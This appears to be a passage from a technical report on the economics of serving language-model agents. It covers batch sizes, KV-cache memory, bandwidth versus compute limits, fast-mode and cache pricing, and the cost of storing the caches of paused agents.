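The first ratio is the 300 that Pope used in his Gemini estimate, and it has changed little over several generations of GPU. Pope calls the second ratio sparsity. He put it at 8 for DeepSeek's model, which gives a batch of about 2,400, and said operators often double or triple that batch size because real hardware falls short of its specifications. But his own figures for the model, 37 billion weights in use out of 700 billion, give a sparsity of 19 and a batch of 5,700.

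The rule is a poor guide to batch size for agents because it leaves out the KV cache. K2.6 has a sparsity of 31, so by the rule its batch should be about 9,800 agents. At 128,000 tokens each, they would need 44 TB of cache on a rack with 13.4 TB of memory.

Epoch AI's analysis puts the balance point much lower, at 870 requests, because it also counts prefill. Each request in its main example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Per request, prefill takes 1 millisecond of arithmetic, while decode takes 868 milliseconds to read the weights a thousand times, shared by the whole batch, plus half a millisecond for the request's own cache. A server can use the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle to do prefill for the next requests, a technique called chunked prefill. The total time for a batch is then the larger of two sums:

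- arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- data movement: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

These are equal when *B* is about 870. Beyond that balance point, a larger batch only slows everyone down. The arithmetic time includes 0.5 milliseconds per request for decode; Epoch AI's earlier figure of 0.3 would raise the balance point to nearly 1,100. With 25,000 input tokens, the balance point drops to 130, because prefill arithmetic grows faster than input length.

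As long as the cache survives between calls, bandwidth remains the limit for agents with long contexts for longer than Epoch AI's model implies. The model treats each request as a single exchange that the server processes from scratch, so it assumes much more prefill than these agents need. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the median call needed prefill for only 875 new tokens.

Pope's other rule of thumb is that a step should take about 15 to 20 milliseconds, the time needed to read all of a GPU's HBM once. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, for example, has 288 GB of HBM and reads about 20 TB per second, so a full read takes about 14.4 milliseconds. The server needs to read each weight or cache entry at most once per step, so a longer step would gain nothing. If a step starts every 20 milliseconds, a request that just misses one waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next and another 20 for that step to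 finish, so it gets its token within 40 milliseconds.

A GB200 rack takes 23 milliseconds to read its full memory once. The newer GB300 rack takes 36, because it has about 50 percent more memory and the same bandwidth. If an operator filled that extra memory with active agents, each would run more slowly than on a GB200 rack. At 30 percent efficiency, a full GB200 rack would need 78 milliseconds per step. Each agent would then generate about 13 tokens per second, which is slower than any of the commercial services Epoch AI checked. Operators must therefore be keeping part of their memory for waiting agents, using models with smaller caches, or getting more than one token out of each step.

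### What can be learned from prices

Companies sell the same model at several speeds, and their prices give outsiders a rough check on these formulas. Suppose a step of length *t* contains a fixed part *f*, for reading the weights and any constant delay, and that each agent adds a time *k* for its cache. The batch is then (*t* − *f*) / *k*, and the rack time per token is

*t* / *B* = *k* / (1 − *f* / *t*)

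When the step time *t* is much longer than *f*, the cost per token is close to *k* and extra speed adds little to it. As *t* approaches *f*, the cost per token rises without limit.

Patel quoted fast mode at six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, which matches the launch price for Claude Opus 4.6 in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. If Anthropic's prices followed its costs and it changed only the batch size, the standard step was 2.8 times as long as the fixed part and the fast step was 1.1 times as long, so fast mode would have been close to the hardware's limit.

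Anthropic then cut the price of fast mode from $150 per million output tokens on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to $50 on Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Pricing* now lists fast mode at twice the standard rate on the current models, still for up to 2.5 times the speed. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists a fast mode at twice the standard price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* reports a speed-up of up to 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same formula, a price ratio of two means standard steps are about four times as long as the fixed part.

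Better hardware or software could have brought the ratio down from six to two, but Anthropic may also have set the first price high to ration a scarce service. It still gives fast mode a separate usage limit and turns requests away when capacity runs out. A customer who switches to fast mode mid-conversation pays the full uncached price for all the earlier context. That would make sense if fast requests run on separate servers. Such servers may sit idle more often, which would add a cost that the formula doesn't include.

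Discounts for customers who can wait are also larger than batching can explain. Pope expected a slow mode to save little, because agents can't share a cache however long they wait. If the fixed part is a quarter of a standard step, an infinitely large batch would cut the cost by 25 percent. Yet both companies take half off for work that can wait. OpenAI also takes 30 percent off background requests if it has two hours to finish them, and 40 percent off if it has eight hours. The extra savings probably come from running the work at quiet times on machines that would otherwise be idle.

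Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens. Patel and Pope took this as a sign that bandwidth heavily limits decode, since the model does roughly the same arithmetic for either kind of token. Epoch AI's timings also show output tokens taking more rack time, but the size of the price ratio is weak evidence because the ratio of rack times changes with batch size. For K2.6 with 8,000 tokens of input, an output token takes 12 times as much rack time as an input token in a batch of 870, and 5 times as much in a batch of about 7,000.

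Anthropic charges exactly five times as much for output as for input on both its smallest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40. OpenAI's main models have the same ratio. If the ratio closely reflected hardware costs, it should also vary from model to model, so it looks like a convention that covers the costs on average.

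Anthropic also charges the same price per output token on most of its recent models whether a request contains 9,000 tokens or 900,000, although the formula implies very different costs. Customers still pay more for long contexts, because Anthropic charges for cached tokens at every call. At current Opus 5.5 prices, the median call in Zhu and colleagues' sessions would cost about 2.4 cents for cached context and 0.4 cents for output.

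### Ways to generate faster

Smaller batches can shorten a step only to its fixed part, so if a standard step is four times as long as that part, they can speed up generation at most fourfold. In October 2026, OpenAI began selling an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports up to eight times the standard speed on NVIDIA's ordinary Blackwell GPUs, which use HBM, so some method other than smaller batches must have contributed.

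One candidate is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model, or an extra module inside the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the predictions in a single step and keeps those before the first mistake. Checking several tokens takes more arithmetic than generating one, but the server reads the weights and each agent's cache only once per check. A larger batch doesn't reduce cache reads per token, so speculative decoding is especially useful for long contexts, which have large caches.

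Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations of speculative decoding triple decode throughput for a given batch. Total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill does not speed up, and the gain disappears once the server is compute-bound. Whole agent runs speed up less. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a version designed for coding agents run in batches. Among the slowest runs, total time fell relative to ordinary decoding by a factor of up to 1.47 at the 90th percentile and 1.39 at the 99th. Producing the guesses took less than 2 milliseconds, and the methods differed mostly in how long checking them took.

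Operators can also speed up generation by splitting a model's weights across more GPUs, which all read their shares at the same time. Pope argues that this has mattered more than faster memory. Memory bandwidth per GPU grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each generation, but the number of GPUs joined by fast links rose from 8 to 72 between NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. Links between racks are about eight times slower than links within a rack, so the method works best within a single rack. Operators can put different layers of a model on different racks, but the layers must run one after another, so this frees memory without making any agent faster.

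The fixed 5 milliseconds per step limits the gains from both of these hardware improvements. In a small batch on the GB200 rack, each step takes 2.9 milliseconds for reading the weights and 5 for everything else, by Epoch AI's calibrated figures, so doubling the bandwidth would make an agent only 22 percent faster. In a batch of 256 agents with a million tokens each, the same change would make them 84 percent faster. On these figures, memory bandwidth limits speed strongly for crowded servers and long contexts, but only weakly for an agent that has a rack almost to itself.

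Some chips don't use HBM. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of SRAM, and spreads a model's layers across several of them. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol runs on this hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, 14 times its standard speed. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU also doesn't use HBM, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

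These chips are limited by their memory capacity. K2.6's weights would fill about 12 Cerebras wafers. One agent with a million tokens of context would take up most of another wafer, and at 128,000 tokens each, only nine agents would fit on a wafer. If the model's cache were as small as that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a wafer would hold nearly 50 agents with a million tokens each, so progress in shrinking caches makes SRAM more practical for long-running work. When OpenAI launched the Cerebras service in August, it offered access only to selected customers and said that access would grow with capacity.

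The Astra version suggests that GPUs with HBM were further from their limits than their ordinary speeds implied. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed works out to about 54 tokens per second. If Astra's is similar, the version that is eight times faster would generate about 430 tokens per second, or one every 2.3 milliseconds. If each speculative step produced three tokens, it could last 7 milliseconds, close to the 7.9 that Epoch AI's calibrated figures give for a small batch. OpenAI has not published these details, and Harris, who writes for NVIDIA, attributes the speed to software that OpenAI improved with the help of its own models. The current premium is also a poor guide to the cost, because OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast on GPT-6.2 Astra and will raise that to six times in March 2027.

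### How much sooner a task would finish

Faster decode shortens only the part of a task that the agent spends in decode. The rest of the time goes on waiting for the model to start answering and on running tools. If decode takes a fraction *p* of the elapsed time and becomes *n* times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / *n*)

times faster. Published measurements of how agents divide their time vary widely:

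- *JS$^2$* (2026) found that agents solving short programming exercises spent 99.9 percent of their time on the model, while agents searching the web spent 60 to 72 percent.
- Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with two open models on five benchmarks. Tools took at most 29 percent of the time, on a set of general research tasks.
- *SPORK* (2026) put tools at 16 percent for tasks with simulated business databases, and at 19 and 37 percent for two kinds of web research.
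- *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) attributed 39 percent of the time in coding tasks to running commands on the local machine, and 62 percent of the time in question answering to searching a local collection of documents.

The share of time an agent spends outside the model depends as much on the setup as on the task. *JS$^2$* and *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* both used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Work outside the model took less than 30 percent of the time when agents searched the web, but most of the time when they searched a local collection. Benchmarks also tend to use small programs that run quickly. In the everyday work that Zhu and colleagues recorded, tools took about 60 percent of the time, and calls lasting more than a minute made up only 4 percent of tool calls but 85 percent of tool time. For Claude Code, the researchers inferred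 tool time from when a call began and ended, so it may include time the agent spent waiting for a person's approval.

Time spent on the model includes prefill as well as decode. Yuan and colleagues found that decode took 91 to 98.6 percent of it, and prefill the rest, on their own server with most of the context in the cache. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that decode also dominates in production traffic, where total time grew in proportion to the length of the output and hardly depended on the input. Decode takes a smaller share in commercial agents that make many short calls. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex took 3.1 seconds to produce its first token at each step. At 61 tokens per second, the median output of 214 tokens then took 3.5 seconds, so almost half of a typical call passed before decode began.

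The delay before the first token can include network traffic and queueing as well as prefill. *JS$^2$* found that as more agents share a server, the main delay shifts from decode to queueing. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the mode's speed-up applies mainly to output tokens per second, not to the time before the first token.

If a one-hour coding task divides its time as in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, tools take 36 minutes and the model takes 24, with about 11 spent waiting for first tokens and 13 on decode. This split is approximate because it applies the Codex medians to the average for both products. A fast mode that makes decode 2.5 times faster saves 8 minutes, so the task finishes in 52 minutes, 1.15 times as fast. Making decode 14 times faster would reduce the total to 48 minutes, and instant decode would reduce it to 47.

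Faster generation helps much more on tasks with more writing and less testing. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own test on GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks such as preparing reports and financial models. Cerebras finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. If generation was 14 times as fast throughout, it must have taken about 88 percent of the time on the standard service. An hour of such work would then take 28 minutes with an ordinary fast mode and 11 on Cerebras.

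None of these studies measured agents that work for days. Longer contexts would slow decode and increase its share of the total time, at least for models that read their whole cache, while long test suites and experiments would reduce that share. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a simulation would gain little from faster memory, but its KV cache would still have to be stored during the wait or recomputed afterward.

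## Which resource runs out first on real agent traffic

Three sets of measurements from the second half of 2026 seem to conflict on which limit a server reaches first when it runs agents, in large part because each group measured something different. The research firm SemiAnalysis found servers running short of space for KV caches. A group at three British universities classed coding agents as compute-bound. NVIDIA reported up to 30 times the agent output per dollar from a new GPU with almost no extra memory capacity.

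### How to read a load test

To find the limit, engineers record real agent sessions, replay them against a server, and raise the number running at once until the server stops completing more requests per second. Lau and colleagues, who built AgentPerfBench this way, point out that most earlier benchmarks test a single level of load and so never find that point. What happens near it indicates which resource is scarce:

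- If compute is scarce, calls queue for prefill and their first tokens arrive later, even though the server still finds most of the context in its cache.
- If bandwidth is scarce, every added agent slows decode for all the others, and total output levels off while the caches still fit.
- If capacity is scarce, the server evicts some caches and has to rebuild them later. Cache hits fall, and total output can fall with them.

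Arif and colleagues saw the capacity pattern when they ran a model with 8 billion weights on one H200, a GPU with 141 GB of HBM. When they raised the server's limit on concurrent requests from 1,000 to 10,000, the cache memory filled almost immediately, and the server began suspending requests and recomputing their caches. The time per output token rose from 0.08 to 0.48 seconds. But the average wait for the first token fell because requests no longer had to queue before starting, so anyone measuring only that wait would have chosen the overloaded setting.

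Full memory suggests that capacity is the limit, but a better test is to change the amount of one resource and measure the effect on output. Arif and colleagues came close to such a test with a 32-billion-weight model on eight H200s. With a full copy of the model on every GPU, each GPU had about 77 GB left for caches, and a batch of requests took 857 seconds. When they split each copy across two GPUs, each GPU had about 109 GB left, and the same batch took 484 seconds. A 14-billion-weight model, which leaves more memory for caches, ran fastest with a full copy on every GPU.

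The extra room in memory probably explains much of the 32-billion-weight model's gain, but splitting the model also halves the weights each GPU reads per step, so bandwidth may explain some of the gain. The traffic was also unlike an agent's, with prompts of about 100 tokens and answers that often ran past 5,000. Some of the researchers work for Micron, which sells memory.

### AgentX: coding sessions on current chips

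SemiAnalysis built its benchmark, AgentX, by recording its employees' Claude Code and Codex calls. It collected more than 8,000 sessions, which had cost over $3 million to run. Quilici and colleagues chose 393 Claude Code sessions for the first version. They replaced the text with a code for each block of 64 tokens, so a replay has the same lengths, pauses and repeated openings as the original session but none of its content.

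About 44 percent of the sessions include subagents, which the main agent launches to handle part of a task with a fresh context. These subagents add bursts of new prefill. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that each run first fills the caches and then measures for an hour, starting a new session whenever one ends.

The median call in the dataset has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In the runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the medians were 88,000 and 413. SemiAnalysis puts the cache hit rate for this kind of traffic above 95 percent, though the two heavily loaded runs below were slightly under that. Both runs used eight-GPU servers with the same serving software and the same amount of ordinary server memory (DRAM) for caches that no longer fit in HBM. The hourly prices come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*.

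| | B200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions at once | 196 | 384 |
| Room for caches in HBM | 22 million tokens | 43 million tokens |
| Lookups served from HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Lookups served from DRAM | nearly 20% | 1.4% |
| Remainder, which needs prefill | about 7% | about 8% |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $1.73 | $2.26 |

The B300 has 50 percent more HBM than the B200, yet it holds almost twice as many tokens of cache. This is because the model's weights take up the same space on both servers:

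gain in cache room = gain in HBM × HBM / (HBM − weights)

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take about 800 GB at four bits each. Eight B200s have 192 GB of HBM each, or 1,536 GB in total, which leaves 736 GB for caches. The formula gives 50 percent × 1,536 / 736, or 104 percent, close to the measured 95 percent. The effect grows with model size. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take about 1,400 GB at four bits, and Quilici and colleagues report that the model doesn't fit on a B200 server.

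Both servers have room to cache about 112,000 tokens per session, so average room cannot explain why so much less of the needed context was in HBM on the B200. A likely explanation is that context lengths vary widely and each GPU keeps a separate cache. One call in a hundred carried at least 675,000 tokens. Four sessions of that size would nearly fill one B200's 2.75-million-token cache, but only about half of one B300's.

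DRAM made up for most of the difference in HBM, so both servers had to run prefill on about the same share of their input. Quilici and colleagues found their throughput "quite similar" after adjusting for cost. A B300 costs 31 percent more per hour, so similar throughput per dollar means that each B300 produced about 31 percent more. If the memory alone was responsible, 1 percent more HBM capacity raised output by about two-thirds of a percent. That estimate is probably too high, since the two chips differ in other ways. Output rose by much less than the number of sessions, as we would expect when twice as many sessions share the same bandwidth.

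Other comparisons of the same two generations gave very different results. At 50 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts V4-Pro's cost per token 47 percent higher on the B300 than on the B200, which would mean that each B300 produced about 11 percent fewer tokens. However, the two chips ran different serving software. SemiAnalysis also tested the rack versions of these chips with fixed prompts of 8,000 tokens. It measured up to 2.83 times the throughput on the newer generation and linked the gain to the newer chips' extra HBM. The value of extra capacity therefore depends heavily on the speed users want and on how the operator arranges the GPUs.

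The shortage is clearer on the older H200. Quilici and colleagues found that it was competitive when serving a few sessions at once but had too little HBM to keep up at high throughput. When it relied heavily on DRAM instead, responses became unreasonably slow.

Software faults can look like a shortage of hardware. With AMD's serving software and 48 simultaneous sessions, only 5.6 percent of V4-Pro's input came from the cache. The server had kept most of the earlier context but not the short stretch of recent tokens that the model needs in order to resume, so it discarded the cache match and repeated the prefill. A software fix raised the hit rate to 96.45 percent on the same hardware. In another test, four GPUs each kept a separate quarter of the cache, and a session that returned to a different GPU had to start again. The hit rate was 28.8 percent when it could have been 96 percent. In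 both cases, someone who looked only at how busy the arithmetic units were might have concluded that the system needed more computing power.

Such fixes also change chip rankings quickly. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that by November, Google's own AI chip, the TPUv7, delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as three GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. That result is for one model, GLM-5.2, with all the chips using eight-bit numbers.

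### AgentPerfBench: compute-bound with the memory full

Lau and colleagues calculated the operational intensity of Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model, with 80 sessions running at once on an H100. It was 2,409 operations per byte for coding agents and 181 for chat. The H100's threshold is 295, so they classed coding agents as compute-bound and chat as memory-bound. They also calculated that the coding agents' caches would overflow the H100's 80 GB of memory by the time 40 sessions were running.

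The "compute-bound" label applies to prefill. In decode, the same calculation gives 78 operations per byte for every type of traffic, well under the threshold. To check the prefill figure, we can use the paper's formula for the intensity of one weight matrix, with *m* rows, *d* columns and two bytes per number. If the processor handles *L* tokens together, the formula simplifies to

intensity = 1 / (1/*L* + 1/*m* + 1/*d*)

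For this model, the paper's figures for each phase all fit 1/*m* + 1/*d* = about 1/2,660. In decode, *L* is the number of sessions, and 80 sessions give 78. In prefill, the paper sets *L* to the agent's full input. For coding agents, that is 12,929 tokens, which gives about 2,200.

But most of that input should already be in the cache, and the main H100 tests had caching switched on, so the calculation counts cached tokens as work. Lau and colleagues attribute the high intensity of coding agents to the context they accumulate, which a working cache saves the server from processing again. Their agents reached about 32,000 tokens over 88 turns, or roughly 370 new tokens per turn. With *L* at 370, the intensity is about 325, only just above the threshold. With the median of 875 new tokens in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, it would be about 660. Prefill is still compute-bound in both cases, and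 a server can raise the intensity further by processing several agents' new tokens together. But processing 370 tokens takes only about a thirty-fifth of the arithmetic needed for 12,929.

The measured speeds suggest that the server often had to process the whole input after all. With coding agents, Llama 3.1 8B's throughput leveled off at 2.4 requests per second. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, two for each weight. At that rate, processing only 370 new tokens per request would use between 1 and 2 percent of the H100's peak computing power, while processing the whole input would use roughly 30 to 50 percent, depending on the average input length, which is a heavy load in practice. The median wait for a first token was 11.7 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for chat.

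Both patterns fit a server that ran out of memory, evicted its caches and spent its time rebuilding them. Lau and colleagues did not record evictions, so this is an inference. If so, the two findings describe the same problem, because the H100's shortage of memory capacity caused its shortage of compute.

Coding requests should finish faster than chat requests when memory is plentiful, because their median output is about 30 tokens and a chat answer runs to hundreds. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate instead fell from 13.5 requests per second for chat to 2.4 for coding. This drop did not occur on gpt-oss-120b, which has about fifteen times as many weights but needs only about a quarter of the cache per token. On two H100s, gpt-oss-120b completed 13.6 requests per second for coding and 11.0 for chat.

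Too little memory capacity also leaves the arithmetic units underused during decode. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 4.4 GB of cache for a context of 32,000 tokens, so an H100 can hold only 14 such sessions. Decode would need more than 330 sessions at once to become compute-bound, even if we ignore the time to read the caches. With 14 sessions, the GPU does about 5 percent of the arithmetic per byte of weights read that it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

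These results probably exaggerate how soon a current commercial service would run out of memory. The newest chip in the study was the H100. The others were the 40 GB version of the older A100 and two gaming cards, the RTX 3090 and RTX 2080 Ti. The largest drop in throughput that the paper highlights, 76 percent, occurred on two RTX 3090s with 48 GB in total. The models had 8 to 120 billion weights, and several use an older cache design that takes far more memory per token than 2026 designs.

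But the study capped contexts at between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, well below AgentX's median, so the same models would run out of memory capacity sooner on real coding sessions. The classification also depends on the chip. An RTX 3090 has a threshold of about 76 operations per byte, so a decode step that performs 78 operations per byte is roughly balanced on that card but strongly memory-bound on an H100.

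### NVIDIA's thirtyfold gain

Elmeleegy argues that HBM capacity matters less than buyers think. His evidence is the thirtyfold gain in output per dollar, measured on AgentX, from Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300, to Vera Rubin, whose GPUs have only about 3 percent more HBM. He compares HBM to a warehouse and bandwidth to its loading docks. Once the docks are fully in use, a larger warehouse can't ship goods any faster.

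NVIDIA ran the tests itself and has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because memory is scarce and expensive and the GPU it is selling has hardly any more of it than the last one. In August, NVIDIA reported a closely related gain of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when each user receives 160 tokens per second. That result was still awaiting SemiAnalysis's review at the time.

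At such a high speed, a moderate improvement in hardware can look enormous. As the step-time formula shows, a server can read caches only in the time left after the fixed part of a step. If each step yields one token, 160 tokens per second allows 6.25 milliseconds per step. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed part takes 6 milliseconds on the old rack and 3 on the new one, and that the new rack reads memory 2.4 times as fast. The new rack then has 3.25 milliseconds to read caches, 13 times the old rack's 0.25, and with its faster memory it can serve about 31 times as many agents. At 50 tokens per second, it could serve only about 3 times as many, provided both racks had room for the caches.

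Other tests of Vera Rubin show smaller gains:

- Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) measured 5 times the performance per dollar on an older model, DeepSeek R1. Their baseline was the GB200 rack, an earlier generation than the one NVIDIA used.
- Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports more than 10 times the agent throughput per watt on MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

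Bandwidth also rose between the two generations, from about 8 TB per second for each GPU to 19.2, so the comparison applies only to capacity. NVIDIA had originally announced 22 TB per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026).

Even there, it doesn't show that capacity is unimportant, since several of NVIDIA's other improvements make better use of the same capacity. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) lists four-bit weights, caches spread across the whole rack, and a system that moves caches that are less active to cheaper memory. Other changes save computation, such as sending each call to a GPU that already holds its context. To isolate the value of capacity, someone would have to run the same traffic on otherwise identical GPUs with different amounts of HBM.

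### Why the answers differ

SemiAnalysis' *Long context* says that long contexts shift the limit from arithmetic to storing and moving KV caches. SemiAnalysis and Lau and colleagues agree that prefill tends to be compute-bound and decode memory-bound, although their conclusions sound opposite. They differ mainly in how much prefill they expect a server to do, which depends on the cache hit rate.

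A rough calculation shows how much the hit rate matters. Suppose 256 agents share the GB200 rack from the last section, running Kimi K2.6, and each makes AgentX's median call. For each agent, every output token then takes 3.4 microseconds for reading weights and 5.4 microseconds for reading an 88,000-token cache. The call's 413 output tokens therefore take 3.6 milliseconds of data movement.

Prefill takes about 0.125 microseconds of arithmetic per new token at short contexts, so prefilling 29,000 new tokens in the call would also take 3.6 milliseconds. That corresponds to a break-even cache hit rate of 67 percent. New tokens late in a long session need more arithmetic because they attend to more earlier tokens. If each one needs four times as much, the break-even rate is 92 percent. Decode's own arithmetic raises both break-even rates slightly.

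The break-even hit rate for this model and rack is therefore between roughly 70 and 95 percent. Bandwidth limits the rack above that rate, and compute limits it below. At the 95.7 percent that Zhu and colleagues found, bandwidth is the limit, while the heavily loaded AgentX servers, at 92 to 93 percent, would be close to break-even. Compute would be by far the tighter limit for a server with a 5.6 percent hit rate, or for one that processed every input from scratch, as Lau and colleagues' formula assumes. Speculative decoding raises the break-even rate further because it reduces the number of times the rack reads its memory.

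Whether bandwidth or capacity runs out first depends on how much of the stored cache a model reads at each step. If eight B300s run V4-Pro with their memory full, reading the 800 GB of weights takes 12.5 milliseconds at full bandwidth, and reading all 1,504 GB of caches would take another 23.5. A model that read all of this at each step could generate at most 28 tokens per second for each agent, so an operator who promised more would run out of bandwidth before filling the memory.

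V4-Pro uses sparse attention, which in some layers reads only about a tenth of what the model stores. If that held for the whole model, a step would take about 15 milliseconds with the memory full, and each agent could get up to 67 tokens per second. The operator could then keep adding agents until memory ran out, which helps explain why capacity stands out in the AgentX runs.

The table summarizes these conditions. A server does not need to meet every condition in a column, and different servers in the same data center can have different limits.

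| | Compute runs out first | Bandwidth runs out first | Capacity runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Prefill | Decode | Either, since caches also take up room between calls |
| Cache hit rate | Low (under roughly 70–95% in the K2.6 example) | High and steady | Falls as more sessions start |
| Context | Long and mostly new | Long and reread for every token | Long, with many sessions open at once |
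| Model | Small cache, so decode moves little data | Reads its whole cache at each step, like K2.6 | Stores much more than it reads, like V4-Pro, or has weights that nearly fill the HBM |
| Chip | Little arithmetic for its bandwidth, like the RTX 3090 | Large HBM for its bandwidth, like the B300 | Little HBM left after the weights, like the B200 running V4-Pro |

Many operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so one group can be compute-bound while the other is memory-bound. If an operator can move GPUs between the groups, a shortage in either one slows the whole service only until the operator rebalances them. The bottleneck can also be outside the GPUs, as with the storage network in *DualPath*. SemiAnalysis found that in some configurations it was the software that assigns calls to GPUs, because that software's work grows with the number and length of open contexts.

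None of these tests covers agents that work for days. The median pause between calls in AgentX was 3.84 seconds, and the replay shortens any pause over five minutes to five minutes. Longer pauses would put more pressure on memory capacity, or on compute if the operator discards the caches and rebuilds them.

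## Keeping waiting agents' context in cheaper memory

An agent waiting for a test suite to finish or a user to reply generates no tokens, but its KV cache still takes up HBM. The operator can keep the cache there, move it to slower memory, or delete it and run prefill again when the agent resumes.

### What a pause costs

In his interview with Patel, Reiner Pope split the cost of a stored cache into a holding cost, which grows with every second of the pause, and a one-off cost of getting the cache back into HBM. Keeping a cache has only the holding cost, deleting it has only the retrieval cost, and offloading has some of each. If we measure all of them in GPU-seconds, the rental price of the GPU drops out:

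- keep: pause × cache size / HBM per GPU
- offload: pause × cache size / HBM per GPU × relative price + transfer time × number of GPUs held up
- delete: prefill time × number of GPUs

The relative price is what a gigabyte of the cheaper memory costs compared with a gigabyte of HBM and its share of the GPU. Deleting becomes cheaper than keeping once the pause exceeds

prefill GPU-seconds × HBM per GPU / cache size

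Halving the bytes per token doubles this threshold. Context length has less effect because a longer context needs both more prefill and more memory.

Suppose a Kimi K2.6 session with 100,000 tokens of context pauses on a GB200 rack. Its cache takes up 3.5 GB, or 1.9 percent of one GPU's 186 GB, so keeping it in HBM uses 0.019 GPU-seconds every second. If prefill takes four times as much work per token, on average, for a long context as for a short one, rebuilding the cache takes 50 milliseconds of the whole rack's time, or 3.6 GPU-seconds.

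The server can offload the cache to DRAM over a 450 GB-per-second link (Baek, Ji and colleagues, 2026, *Hot-Cold Tiering of HBM and High Bandwidth Flash for Agentic LLM Serving*). It can also use flash, the memory in solid-state drives. In the servers that *DualPath* describes, eight GPUs share one 50 GB-per-second storage link, so loading 3.5 GB takes 0.07 seconds, or 0.56 GPU-seconds if all eight GPUs have to wait. The table uses illustrative relative prices of 1/20 for DRAM and 1/500 for flash.

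| Cost in GPU-seconds | 10-second pause | 5-minute pause | 1-hour pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in HBM | 0.19 | 5.6 | 68 |
| Offload to DRAM | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| Offload to flash | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Delete and recompute | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

On these assumptions, DRAM is cheapest for pauses of up to about ten minutes, and flash is cheapest after that until the pause approaches a day. Deleting the cache becomes cheaper than keeping it in HBM after a little over three minutes, but cheaper than keeping it in DRAM only after about an hour. If DRAM cost twice as much, flash would match its cost at five minutes. For the ten-second pause, the choice hardly matters, because keeping the cache in HBM costs an extra 0.16 GPU-seconds, or about a hundredth of a cent at the $2 per GPU-hour that Pope used.

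The first row is also based on the assumption that HBM is scarce. But at 128,000 tokens of context per agent, this rack's HBM can hold more than three times as many K2.6 agents as its bandwidth can serve at 35 tokens per second. The operator could therefore keep more than two waiting agents in HBM for every active one before moving any to cheaper memory would help.

### What cache prices suggest about the memory used

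AI companies charge customers for cached context, and Pope used those prices to guess which type of memory holds the caches. Patel quoted $5 per million tokens for fresh input, $6.25 per million to write to a cache that lasts five minutes, and more for a cache that lasts an hour. Reading cached tokens cost about a tenth as much as fresh input. Patel suggested that the five-minute cache was in HBM and the one-hour cache in DRAM.

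Pope thought both were in slower memory. Holding a cache takes up a fraction of a device for the length of the pause, and retrieving it takes up the whole device for a moment. These two uses are equal when

pause = device capacity / device bandwidth

Pope calls this the drain time. It is about 20 milliseconds for HBM, as discussed earlier, and he put it at 1 to 10 seconds for DRAM, about a minute for flash and about an hour for a spinning disk. He concluded that the two lifetimes probably corresponded to flash and disk, though he was surprised that anyone would use disks for this.

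That is an inference from prices, and the companies' later publications only partly support it. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that KV caches are "held in memory only", which seems to rule out disk and probably flash. OpenAI's models do use a slower tier. Microsoft's *prompt caching*, which covers OpenAI models on its cloud, says that the 24-hour option moves caches to storage attached to the GPU servers when memory is full.

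The drain-time rule is also a poor way to find the cheapest memory. In the example above, DRAM is cheapest for a five-minute pause even though its drain time is a few seconds. Cache lifetimes also differ between companies in ways that hardware doesn't explain. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the fresh input price to write context to a cache that lasts five minutes. OpenAI charges the same multiple for at least 30 minutes, and 2.5 times the fresh price for 12 hours.

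Cached reads have also become cheaper relative to fresh input. Anthropic now charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached reads on both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is a twentieth of the fresh input price on Opus and a fortieth on Fable.

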